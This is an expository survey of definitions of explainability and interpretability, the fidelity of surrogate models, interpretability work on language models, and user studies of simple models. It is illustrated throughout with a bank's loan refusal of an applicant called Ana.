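Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, criticize the "interchangeable misuse" of interpretability and explainability. They call interpretability a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability an active one, which covers whatever a model does to clarify its workings. Their definition of explainable AI begins "Given an audience" and requires the system to produce details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. They include the audience because both the choice of details and their clarity depend on it.

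The paper soon blurs the distinction between "interpretable" and "explainable", because its glossary calls a model interpretable if it can explain itself or convey its meaning in terms that people understand. The paper also counts any way of simplifying a model as a method of explainable AI. By that standard, the bank's analyst has used such a method once the tree is built. By the paper's definition, however, the analyst has succeeded only if the tree makes something clear to an audience.

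The NIST report *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) uses "explanation" only for an accurate description of the mechanism behind an output, mostly for technical readers. An interpretation is what the output means to the person who has to act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

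NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, makes the same division. Explainability concerns how a system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means to the user. Doran and colleagues instead use "interpretable" for a system that shows how and "explainable" for one that should say why. A bank that ordered an "explainable" model in NIST's sense might receive an excellent technical description of its workings and still have nothing to tell Ana. NIST reduces this risk by asking for descriptions suited to the user's role, knowledge and skill.

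A deeper disagreement is whether an explanation depends on its audience. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, say it doesn't, though Páez disputed this. In their paper, a complete account of a network's weights and of Ana's application explains the refusal, even if nobody can follow it. A more complicated explanation may be worse, but it is still an explanation. Interpreting an explanation means producing another one from it that is easier to understand.

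Erasmus and colleagues distinguish several ways of interpreting an explanation. One is to narrow what is being explained. Newton's law of gravitation explains the forces between every pair of planets, and a version restricted to the Earth explains only those between the Earth and each of the others. LIME does something similar when it concentrates on cases like Ana's. Another way is to approximate, as the bank's tree does. Erasmus and colleagues point out that a tree can imitate a network as closely as anyone likes if it can grow without limit, but that the gain in understanding shrinks as the tree grows.

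They argue against audience-relative definitions by pointing out that, although understanding something requires having an explanation of it, failing to understand it doesn't imply having no explanation. Students, for instance, can often explain things that they don't yet understand. The logic is sound, but it doesn't refute Bohlender and Köhl, who chose to count a representation as an explanation only when it succeeds with its audience and never derived that definition from the premise that understanding requires an explanation.

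Much of this dispute is verbal. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the weights explain Ana's refusal but she doesn't understand the explanation. Bohlender and Köhl would say that nobody has explained it to her yet. Both would expect the same result if she received a printout of the weights, and both would want her to get something better. What she should get remains a substantive question. Because g approximates f, there is some reason to hope that understanding g will help her understand f, but an approximation that is close on average can still be wrong in Ana's case.

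Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, treats interpreting and explaining as things people do, calling them sense-reading and sense-giving. The words, Zhong writes, are "not disjoint labels to AI systems". The bank's analyst interprets the model by studying the tree, then explains it in a letter to Ana. Ana interprets the letter in turn, perhaps not as the analyst intended. Even when a model is interpretable, someone still has to communicate the relevant result.

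Zhong defines explainability as the capacity to give an account that is intended to make something understandable, so a letter that leaves Ana baffled is still an attempt to explain, though a failed one. Zhong would have the analyst record the source, assumptions and limits of every claim. The analyst would list reading a rule that the model actually uses and fitting a surrogate as different kinds of operation, so a claim taken from the bank's tree would be marked as coming from an imitation. Zhong has not tested whether such records help anyone, and says that a well-documented explanation may still be wrong or useless.

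Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, go in the opposite direction and define interpretability mathematically. Their definition is relative to a "bounded formal user", an idealised reader with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies to a case, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three conditions:

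- The model and the user mean the same by each concept.
- Once the values of those concepts are fixed, the model's output is fixed too.
- The model combines the concepts only in ways that the user can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions fails.

To test whether a model and a user share a concept w, they look at what happens when a case z changes into another case z′. If the user's score for the concept goes up, the model's score must go up as well:

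if c_user(z′) > c_user(z), then c_model(z′) > c_model(z)

The definition leaves out the size of the increase because people measure things in different units. Strictly, the condition applies to changes that would raise the user's score in every case. Suppose Ana counts student loans as debts and the bank doesn't. If she takes out a student loan, her debts rise by her count but not by the bank's, so they don't mean the same thing by "debts". A decision tree with two short questions can fail the definition because of this mismatch alone.

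If Ana and the bank agree on what debts and income are, the tree meets all three conditions. The original model doesn't meet the second one for a user whose only concepts are debts and income, because missed payments can change its answer while both stay the same. The problem with the surrogate is that it is interpretable in these concepts while the model it imitates is not, however often the two agree.

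Barbiero and colleagues can measure whether a model meets their three conditions, and can build models that meet them by design. Nobody can do either with Bohlender and Köhl's definitions as they stand. The trade-off is that the three conditions leave out the explanandum, the thing to be explained. Barbiero and colleagues' ideal user can work through the tree, but the conditions don't cover whether this user had a question or found the answer.

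### Does "understanding" only move the problem?

One objection to the audience-relative definitions is that they define "explanation" in terms of "understanding", which is also unclear. Bohlender and Köhl admit this, but reply that understanding is more tangible because psychologists study it and engineers have some sense of what it is to understand a system. They also think the definition leaves the decision to the right people. Engineers can judge whether they understand when they are the audience, but when the audience is customers, someone has to study them.

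The reply is fair, but the definition is then only as good as its test of understanding. Leue and colleagues count someone as understanding a matter if they have "one or several" of the abilities that go with understanding, which range from recognising content to designing it. Having just one seems too little, since Ana recognises everything in the tree and would pass on that basis alone.

Success at a single task is not enough to show understanding either. Bohlender and Köhl suggest checking whether an engineer can find and fix a fault after receiving an explanation of it, but they note that an engineer who simply receives the corrected code can fix the fault without understanding it. Similarly, if the bank told Ana to apply again in two years, she might get her loan without ever learning why she had been refused. Several what-if questions of the kind Páez's account calls for would be a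 better test, particularly if they included cases that the explanation didn't mention.

Another objection is that a comforting story might count as an explanation if an explanation is whatever produces understanding in its audience. To guard against this, the definitions require an explanation to carry information, which for Bohlender and Köhl can't be false, and require the audience to understand the matter, not merely feel that they do. Phillips and colleagues get a similar result by treating explanation, meaningfulness and accuracy as separate requirements. In their scheme, a system can supply an explanation that its audience finds meaningful but that isn't true. A comforting story is then an explanation, but an inaccurate one, which is closer to how people ordinarily speak.

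Sheh and Monteath say that when a service robot does something surprising, it may be better to give the user an explanation that is easy to accept than one that is true, as long as it matches what the robot does in situations people are likely to see. For investigating accidents or checking that a company has obeyed the law, they want the real reason. Ana needs the real reason too, because she may spend a year acting on the answer.

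Stories that are partly true are the hard cases. Suppose the bank writes to Ana that her debts were too high. Her debts added 20 points to the model's estimate in the earlier SHAP example, so the letter has some basis, and she might well feel that she understands the decision. But if she were asked the three earlier what-if questions about lower debts and no missed payments, she would probably give the same answers as the tree and get two wrong.

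## How well a surrogate represents the original model

A printed note that the tree differs from the bank's model in 7% of cases would be accurate for the 1,000 test applications as a whole, but it could be badly wrong for some readers.

### Who the 70 applicants are

Suppose the tree and the model disagree on 70 of the 1,000 applications. Self-employed people submitted 100 of the applications and account for 50 of the disagreements, while the other 900 applications account for 20.

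| Applicants | Number | Tree and model agree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |

For self-employed applicants, the tree matches the model's yes-or-no decision only half the time, no better than a coin toss. For everyone else, it disagrees with the model in about one case in 45.

Overall fidelity also depends on who applies. If self-employed people made up 30% of applicants and fidelity within each group stayed the same, overall fidelity would be 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 97.8%, or about 83%, even though neither the tree nor the model had changed.

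Small groups are harder to assess. If the surrogate matches the model on 50 of 100 self-employed applicants, the true match rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. If it matches on 5 of 10, the range is roughly 19% to 81%. The analyst can narrow the range by inventing more self-employed applicants and running them through the model, as long as the invented applicants are realistic.

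Fidelity can also look high because the original model nearly always gives the same answer. If a model approved 93% of applicants, a surrogate tree with no questions that approved everybody would have a fidelity of 93%. Poyiadzi and colleagues report agreement separately for each of the model's two answers, which would expose such a tree because it would match every approval and no refusals.

### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

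The bank's analyst could improve the tree by adding questions for self-employed people, which would make it longer. The analyst could instead limit the tree to applicants who aren't self-employed. Its fidelity would then be 97.8% with no extra questions, but it would cover only nine in ten applicants.

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, where coverage is the range of inputs the surrogate is supposed to imitate. They illustrate it with small artificial data sets. In one, a neural network has learned a curved boundary between two interlocking crescents of points. The researchers drew a circle around one point, sampled 2,000 points inside the circle and fitted a surrogate to the network's answers. The surrogate was a logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary.

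In the largest circle, the surrogate's straight boundary matched the network's curved one poorly. The match improved as the circle shrank, then levelled off. The weight on one of the two inputs also changed sign, from positive in the largest circle to negative in the smaller ones. Two readers, one with the surrogate from the largest circle and one with a surrogate from a smaller circle around the same point, would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about that input.

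The researchers then fitted 500 surrogates for each circle size, using a fresh sample of 200 points every time, to see how much the results depended on the particular sample. Fidelity still tended to fall as the circle grew, and the weight still changed sign.

On data where the network's boundary was roughly a ring, decision trees of unlimited size matched the network well whatever the region's radius, but they needed fewer questions in smaller regions. On diabetes data, where the surrogates were weighted sums, smaller regions generally gave better fidelity for a given complexity limit.

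Most of these examples have only two inputs, so they can't show how severe the trade-off would be for a bank's model. Poyiadzi and colleagues expect models with many inputs to be harder, because the analyst needs more samples to fill the neighbourhood. Their experiments still give good reason not to look for one correct radius. They recommend that users compare surrogates across a range of sizes and, when two are equally simple and faithful, prefer the one that covers more.

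Which of the three to fix in advance depends on the reader. An inspector who is reviewing the whole system might insist on full coverage and a fidelity of at least 95%, then ask for the simplest tree that qualifies:

minimise Ω(g), subject to fidelity(g, f) ≥ 0.95 over all applicants

Ana would give up most of the coverage, because she needs a surrogate that is right about applicants who differ from her in the ways she is asking about.

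### What counts as near

Choosing a neighbourhood for a local surrogate also means choosing which question to answer. Suppose a model's probability of refusal falls by 2 percentage points for each credit account an applicant holds, up to four accounts, and rises by 2 points for each account after that. An applicant with two accounts wants to know how they affect her chance of refusal. A straight line fitted with equal weight to every number of accounts from zero to four slopes down by 2 points per account, while one fitted from zero to twelve slopes up by about 0.9.

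The analyst made no mistake with either line. The narrow line shows what would happen if this customer opened one more account, while the wide line shows a trend across customers in general. If the customer took the wide line as advice, she would avoid opening an account that would have helped her.

In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compared how six methods choose their neighbourhoods. LIME samples around the case itself. GSLS finds the nearest case with the opposite decision and samples around that one. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate similar cases, some with the same decision and some with the other. KernelSHAP, a way of estimating SHAP values, holds some of the case's features fixed and averages over the rest. When they applied the methods to the same point and the same neural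 network, the sampled regions looked very different.

For Ana, LIME might generate mostly applicants the model also refuses. GSLS would start from the most similar applicant the model approves, perhaps one with the same debts but no missed payments. That comparison is probably closer to what she wants to know.

The same researchers ran LIME and KernelSHAP with their default settings on one randomly chosen prediction by a random forest, and the two explanations conflicted. One case can't show how often this happens. But a user who gets conflicting explanations has no good way to choose between them, because the methods' designers never specified exactly which need each method serves. LIME's default width, for instance, is a rule of thumb based on the number of inputs and doesn't adapt to the case. Poyiadzi and colleagues think researchers have produced solutions before defining the problem,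 and they would start with the user instead. A customer who was refused may want a comparison with similar customers who were approved, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination.

### A second tree with the same score

Suppose Ana is an employee. The bank's tree matches the model's decisions for nearly 98% of employees, including Ana, so she might reasonably expect the tree to give the right reason for the model's decision about her.

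The analyst now fits another tree, which asks about missed payments instead of debts:

1. If the applicant has missed any payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is under €2,500 a month, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

This payments tree also agrees with the original model on 930 of the 1,000 applications. It refuses Ana for her missed payments, while the original debt tree refuses her for her debts.

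The scores can be equal because most people with heavy debts have also missed payments. Only applicants who earn at least €2,500 and have one of these problems without the other get different answers from the two trees. Say there are 60 of them, and the model sides with each tree half the time:

| Applications | Number | Debt tree matches model | Payments tree matches model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trees agree with each other | 940 | 900 | 900 |
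| The trees disagree | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 930 | 930 |

Ana has both problems, so she is not among the 60. The analyst can't use Ana's application or the two fidelity scores to choose between the trees.

Querying the model about invented applicants can distinguish between the two trees, as with the tied surrogates described earlier. If the model gives the answers assumed for Ana, the payments tree correctly predicts that lower debts alone would not change the decision and that a clean payment record would. The debt tree gets both wrong. The payments tree is still not the true account of the model, because the model's decisions matched the debt tree instead for 30 other applicants. The payments tree would give some of them a wrong reason.

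A surrogate can match the original model's outputs closely and still mislead its readers. Rudin's objection about COMPAS concerned this problem, and a higher fidelity score would not necessarily have answered it. Marques-Silva mentions a related fault, where the same explanation was consistent with both an approved loan application and a declined one. "Her debts were above 40% of her income" has this fault in Ana's case, because the model would approve her with the same debts if she had missed no payments.

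Reasoning precisely about a surrogate does not ensure that the explanation holds for the original model. Some researchers have proposed fitting a simpler model, such as a random forest, around one case and using automated logic to find exactly which features guarantee the simpler model's answer. They conjecture that the explanation will also be accurate enough for the original model. Marques-Silva, who favours logical methods, writes that nobody had yet shown this in practice.

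The bank therefore needs to give people more than a single percentage. It could write a better note by explaining that the rules match about 98% of the system's decisions for most applicants but only half for self-employed ones, and that the system may reach the same decision as the rules for a different reason. Ana would also need the answers to the what-if queries, since she couldn't tell from a general warning which tree to believe.

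### Replacement models for language models

Some surrogates for language models imitate the original's internal steps as well as its outputs. In each layer of a language model, an attention step moves information between tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes it. The neurons can be hard to interpret because many respond to several apparently unrelated things.

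In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a more readable substitute for the MLP blocks. This substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, is made of artificial units called features. Training pushes each feature to stay inactive most of the time, in the hope that it will stand for something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a sum ending in 5. The largest substitute for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at a typical token.

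Replacing every MLP block with the substitute produces a "replacement model", which is in effect a global surrogate. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of test prompts. The researchers had kept only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed many easy ones.

This 50% is more impressive than the bank tree's 50% for self-employed applicants, because a language model has thousands of possible output tokens and a random guess would almost never match. Still, the replacement model's output would have been different on half of these prompts. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the same figure and notes that the model was relatively small.

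Ameisen and colleagues therefore study a corrected version, called a local replacement model, for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP block's true output, y, and the substitute's output, ŷ. Then they add that difference back:

corrected output = ŷ + e, where e = y − ŷ

They also freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The correction guarantees that the corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The bank's analyst could likewise make any surrogate match the model's score for Ana by adding the difference between the two scores. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same correction, notes that the match holds only for the given input.

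The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the prompt's tokens activate features and how those features affect one another and the output. The corrections appear as "error nodes", which influence other parts of the graph but have no explanation. In one example, someone scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for malware, and Claude refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

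Freezing attention also leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. The model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is what most people would want explained. Features that seem to mark the correct option were found only after further investigation.

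### Whether the steps match

Ameisen and colleagues say the features may use a different mechanism from the MLP blocks, even where they reproduce the blocks' outputs accurately. The researchers test this by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph had one pathway for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the size and added 9 to itself for the last digit. This is fairly good evidence that the pathways are separate. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to itself.

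A broader test compared the effects of matching changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graphs may therefore describe a feature's effects reasonably well in nearby layers but poorly in much later ones.

Making a surrogate simpler can also make it less faithful to the original model. Ameisen and colleagues let each feature write to several layers, which shortened the average path through the graph for one prompt from 3.7 steps to 2.3. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a chain of seven similar features was reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the idea of Copenhagen over several layers, the graph omits those steps.

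### The work of reading a graph

An attribution graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so researchers remove the less influential parts. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the influence on its important nodes comes from features rather than errors. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered the score to 0.58.

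Researchers then have to work out what the remaining features represent by looking at texts that activate each one, labeling it, and grouping related features by hand. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words, and captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

Experts also misinterpret features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the error because they could check every two-digit sum, whereas nobody can check every case of a vaguer idea such as refusal. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping features automatically to reduce the work. The replacement model is easier to read than the original, but a customer who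 wanted to know why a chatbot gave her a certain answer could not use it.

### What later work found

Some later replacement models score much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports one that matched the original, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 98.7% of tokens. The researchers used a different kind of transcoder and measured the match on the prompts they were studying, so the result doesn't show that the method has improved from 50% to 98.7%. Like the bank's figure, it depends on the inputs tested.

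Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that reproducing a layer's output more accurately doesn't always make a better replacement model. They kept only the original layer's most active neurons and added a small trained correction. This replacement reproduced the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Part of what the transcoders had learned apparently made little difference to what the model did.

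They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 (2%) had a close match in the other run, and those accounted for about 14% of feature activity. An analyst might therefore describe the same layer differently depending on which run they read, which is the bank's two-tree problem on a much larger scale. Most of the matching features corresponded closely to single neurons in the original model.

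A further test compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input. In one model, their alignment was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to penalise differences in these responses, as well as in the outputs, during training. For the bank, this would mean fitting the surrogate to what-if answers as well as past decisions. This seems sensible, although a surrogate could still respond correctly to small changes and wrongly to large ones.

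Shabalin and Piotrowski's results come mainly from transcoders that handle one layer at a time, and the researchers measured readability automatically, not with human readers. Transcoders also picked out very specific things, such as particular two-word phrases, better than neurons did. A transcoder may sometimes be tidier than the original model. When a model translated the Russian word for "red", the transcoder had features devoted to red, but the model itself used three neurons that each respond to other things too. The researchers are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

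Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly instead of using a surrogate, much as Rudin would have people read the model that makes the decision. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

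Reading the original model's neurons directly avoids the question of whether a surrogate is faithful, but there may be too many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

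Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models' internal activity and investigating why they misbehaved in particular cases.

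## What people understand when they are shown a simple model

A surrogate that matched the bank's model on every application would still be useless to Ana if she couldn't understand it. Craven and Shavlik counted the questions in their trees because they thought comprehensibility was too hard to measure directly. Other researchers have since tested what people can do when shown a simple model.

These experiments measure four different things, which are easy to confuse. For the bank's tree, they are whether Ana can:

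- predict what the tree will do with an applicant who earns €3,000 a month and has debts at 30% of income
- answer "what if" questions, such as whether a smaller debt would change the decision
- notice when a decision is wrong or a rule makes no sense
- feel that she understands.

### Predicting the output

Huysmans and colleagues, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), gave inexperienced users the same kind of model in different layouts and measured how accurate, fast and confident their answers were. A decision table is a grid that lists every combination of conditions and the answer for each. Lage, Chen and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) that the users were more accurate with tables on a credit-scoring problem and also preferred them. Lage and her colleagues also mention an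 older study in which people preferred trees to tables for games, so the best layout may depend on the subject. This kind of comparison can show which layout is easiest, but not whether people understand it well enough to rely on it.

People shown a simple model do very well on easy questions about it. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four short versions of models for loans and online fraud on people who work in finance and on AI researchers. When they were asked how a stated condition affected the prediction, between 92% and 100% of answers were correct. But someone can know that heavy debts count against an applicant and still be unable to work out who gets a loan.

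Neither experiment tested whether a surrogate helps people predict the original model. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) did so in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained small neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, then fitted surrogates to the networks. Of the 340 participants recruited online, some learned from a tree with two or three levels of questions, some from a weighted sum, and some from both. Each predicted the network's answer in 40 cases. The researchers called the answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about wine or mushrooms.

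When participants could see the tree, they were right in 74.8% of wine cases and 78.7% of mushroom cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When they had to remember it, they were right in 63.9% of cases in each set. The tree's depth (two or three levels) made no significant difference. The weighted sum was easier to remember, but it helped less than the tree on the mushroom cases, where participants were right 65.6% of the time when they could see the sum.

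Some of these errors came from the tree and not the reader, because the researchers chose cases in which the surrogate matched the network only 90% of the time. Let r be the share of cases in which someone reads the tree correctly. If people misread it equally often whether it is right or wrong, then

share of correct predictions = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r)

The second term covers people who misread a wrong tree and so get the right answer by accident. Solving for r gives about 0.81 for the wines and 0.86 for the mushrooms, which suggests that people misapplied a very small tree about once in every five to seven attempts. The estimate is rough because participants saw the network's answer after each case and could learn from it.

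Many tests of surrogates leave out the original model. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people looked at a decision tree and situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and worked out what move the tree would make. The researchers scored their answers against the tree's moves, so someone could get a perfect score and still be unable to predict the moves of the game-playing program the tree was meant to explain.

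The largest set of experiments used a simple model that made the predictions itself, so there was no surrogate that could differ from the original. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two factors (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. For the ordinary apartments, everyone saw the same predictions.

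In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-factor model's weights guessed best, and the result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to ordinary US levels. This supports the claim that a short model is easy to follow. But participants who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind even those who saw no weights, although most technical papers would also count a model with eight weights as short.

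### Mistaking the first question for the most important

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested people who might use such models at work. Half of their 336 participants worked in schools and half in property. They had to anticipate whether a model would predict that a student would fail, or that a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a weighted sum, and one random forest, with or without SHAP values.

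People predicted the forest's outputs about as well as those of the interpretable models, with no statistically significant difference. This doesn't rule out that a tree helps, because each person predicted only one case per model, and everyone, including those who saw the forest without SHAP values, was told which factors mattered most overall. A reader who knows that a model relies mainly on earlier grades can often guess what it will predict for a student. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a system does without knowing how it works, much as they can use a television.

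Participants also had to name the factor most important to the model overall. They did worst with the tree, often choosing the factor in its first question or one of its last. A factor's position is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the bank's tree refuses 100 applicants at its first question, about debts, and 300 at its second, about income. Ana might think debts matter most because they come first, although income accounts for three times as many refusals.

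The answers about houses show the confusion. Of the 76 people who saw the tree, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the house's grade. Of the 84 who saw the weighted sum, 71 chose the grade. People disagreed much less in the school survey, where 65 of the 83 who saw the tree chose the first-year grade.

Sokol and Vogt cite this mistake as evidence that a transparent model can mislead some readers. It is good evidence that this happens, but not of how often. The researchers showed participants one student or house and then asked about the model as a whole. They acknowledge that some people answered about the single case instead, and they think the scores are probably too low as a result.

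### What slows readers down

Technical papers usually measure a model's simplicity by its length. Lage and colleagues tested whether length is what makes rules hard to use. They wrote sets of rules by hand about which meals imaginary aliens like, or which medicines suit them, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed a set of practice questions.

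The researchers varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each, how often a condition reappeared, and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a combination of conditions that readers have to work out before they can apply a rule. For example, the bank might define a "stretched" applicant as one with heavy debts and a low income, and use that word in other rules.

New concepts slowed people down most. Each one added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with about 1 second for each extra rule. Repeating a condition had no statistically significant effect on their speed.

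More surprisingly, people answered between 8 and 13 seconds faster when the researchers wrote out the whole combination in each rule instead of naming it, even though this made the rules longer. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make rules harder to scan. Names might become more useful with practice, since a loan officer who uses the word "stretched" every day no longer has to look it up. Participants in this experiment had little chance to get that practice, because each question showed a supposedly different alien.

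None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so most of the difficulty probably showed up as extra time. A bank customer who hasn't been told to be accurate might stop reading. The rules also weren't approximating another model, so the experiment can show what makes rules hard to read but not whether reading them helps anyone understand a neural network.

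Even so, the results give reason to doubt that counting a model's questions or symbols shows how easy it is to understand. A ten-line model in familiar words may be easier to use than a four-line one that depends on three new definitions.

### Answering "what if" questions

Ana mainly wants to know what she could change. Lage and colleagues asked people whether changing one fact about the alien would make a right recommendation wrong, or a wrong one right. In the experiments on length, answering this question took 14 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, and the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high. This is partly because people have to work through the rules twice, once for each version of the facts.

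After the 40 predictions, Rawshan and colleagues gave participants a harder task, which was to change one factor in each of another 40 cases so that the neural network would give the opposite answer. On the wine data, participants who had learned from the tree succeeded in 26.8% of attempts, and those who had learned from the weighted sum succeeded in 43.6%. On the mushroom data, the success rates did not differ significantly.

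The low scores have at least two causes, which the experiment can't fully separate. One is that some people reasoned badly. In an earlier study, 24 students thought aloud, and some saved effort by repeating a change that had worked, or that they thought had worked, in a previous case. The researchers later built a computer model of how participants reasoned and used it to attribute about 43% of the attempts with trees to this habit.

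The surrogate also contributed to the failures. Suppose the tree splits wines at 11% alcohol. Raising a wine's alcohol from 10.9% to 11.1% changes the tree's answer, but the network may have no threshold there. In simulations, larger changes succeeded more often, which the researchers took as a sign that the surrogates' decision boundaries differed substantially from the networks'. People who had learned from the tree made smaller changes than the others, probably because they remembered its exact thresholds.

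Ana would run into the same problem if she read the bank's tree correctly and paid her debts down to 39%. Researchers could measure how common this is by scoring each answer twice, once against the surrogate and once against the original model.

### Noticing errors

People can predict an output by following a model's steps, but they usually need outside knowledge to notice that the output is wrong. Sokol and Vogt call the first procedural reasoning and the second creative reasoning. Developers use surrogates partly to find faults, so it matters whether a readable model helps with creative reasoning.

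Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a simple model's weights helps people notice when its prediction is wrong. They used an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's price than those who could not. The result was the same in their second experiment.

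The likely reason is that people were so busy with the numbers that they overlooked the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its error better than those who saw the weights in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Here, a short note from someone who knew where the model might fail helped more than seeing the whole model.

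People who could see the two weights didn't use the model better on ordinary apartments either. On average, they departed from its predictions as much as people who saw the eight-factor model without weights, and would have done better to accept them. But the participants were members of the public with little at stake, and an estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms at once.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and charts of how it worked. Some had an additive model, which is readable because it adds up a separate curve for each factor, and others had SHAP charts of an opaque model.

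The researchers had set up six common problems, either by planting faults in the data or by asking questions designed to expose them. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as programs sometimes do when they fill in missing values with an average. The charts then showed a sharp rise in predicted income at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. One wrote that the effect was unexplained but that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of doubt as noticing.

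Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, but only one questioned three different labels for federal employees. The experiment had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the charts made participants less alert or participants would have missed the same problems anyway.

### Feeling that one understands

The same 11 data scientists rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 more and asked what the scores on the charts represented. Only 5.6% described the scores accurately for charts of a single prediction, and 1.9% did for the other charts. About half didn't understand them at all.

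In the survey, people who were more confident in their understanding did tend to read values off the charts more accurately (a correlation of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match). But someone may rightly feel able to read a chart and still miss what is wrong with the model behind it. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less effort. This gives Rudin some support, although the two groups were looking at different underlying models.

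Some survey participants saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the factor names so that the least important ones appeared at the top. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing as the others to deploy it. Few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the charts.

Other experiments also found gaps between what people felt and what they could do. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, people understood all four versions about equally well, but they rated the three simplified rules easier than a short formula that multiplies the factors. Preferences also varied by job. People in finance chose a "directional" rule in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers chose points-based versions in 72% of theirs. Designers who surveyed only AI researchers would therefore have picked a version that people in finance usually didn't choose.

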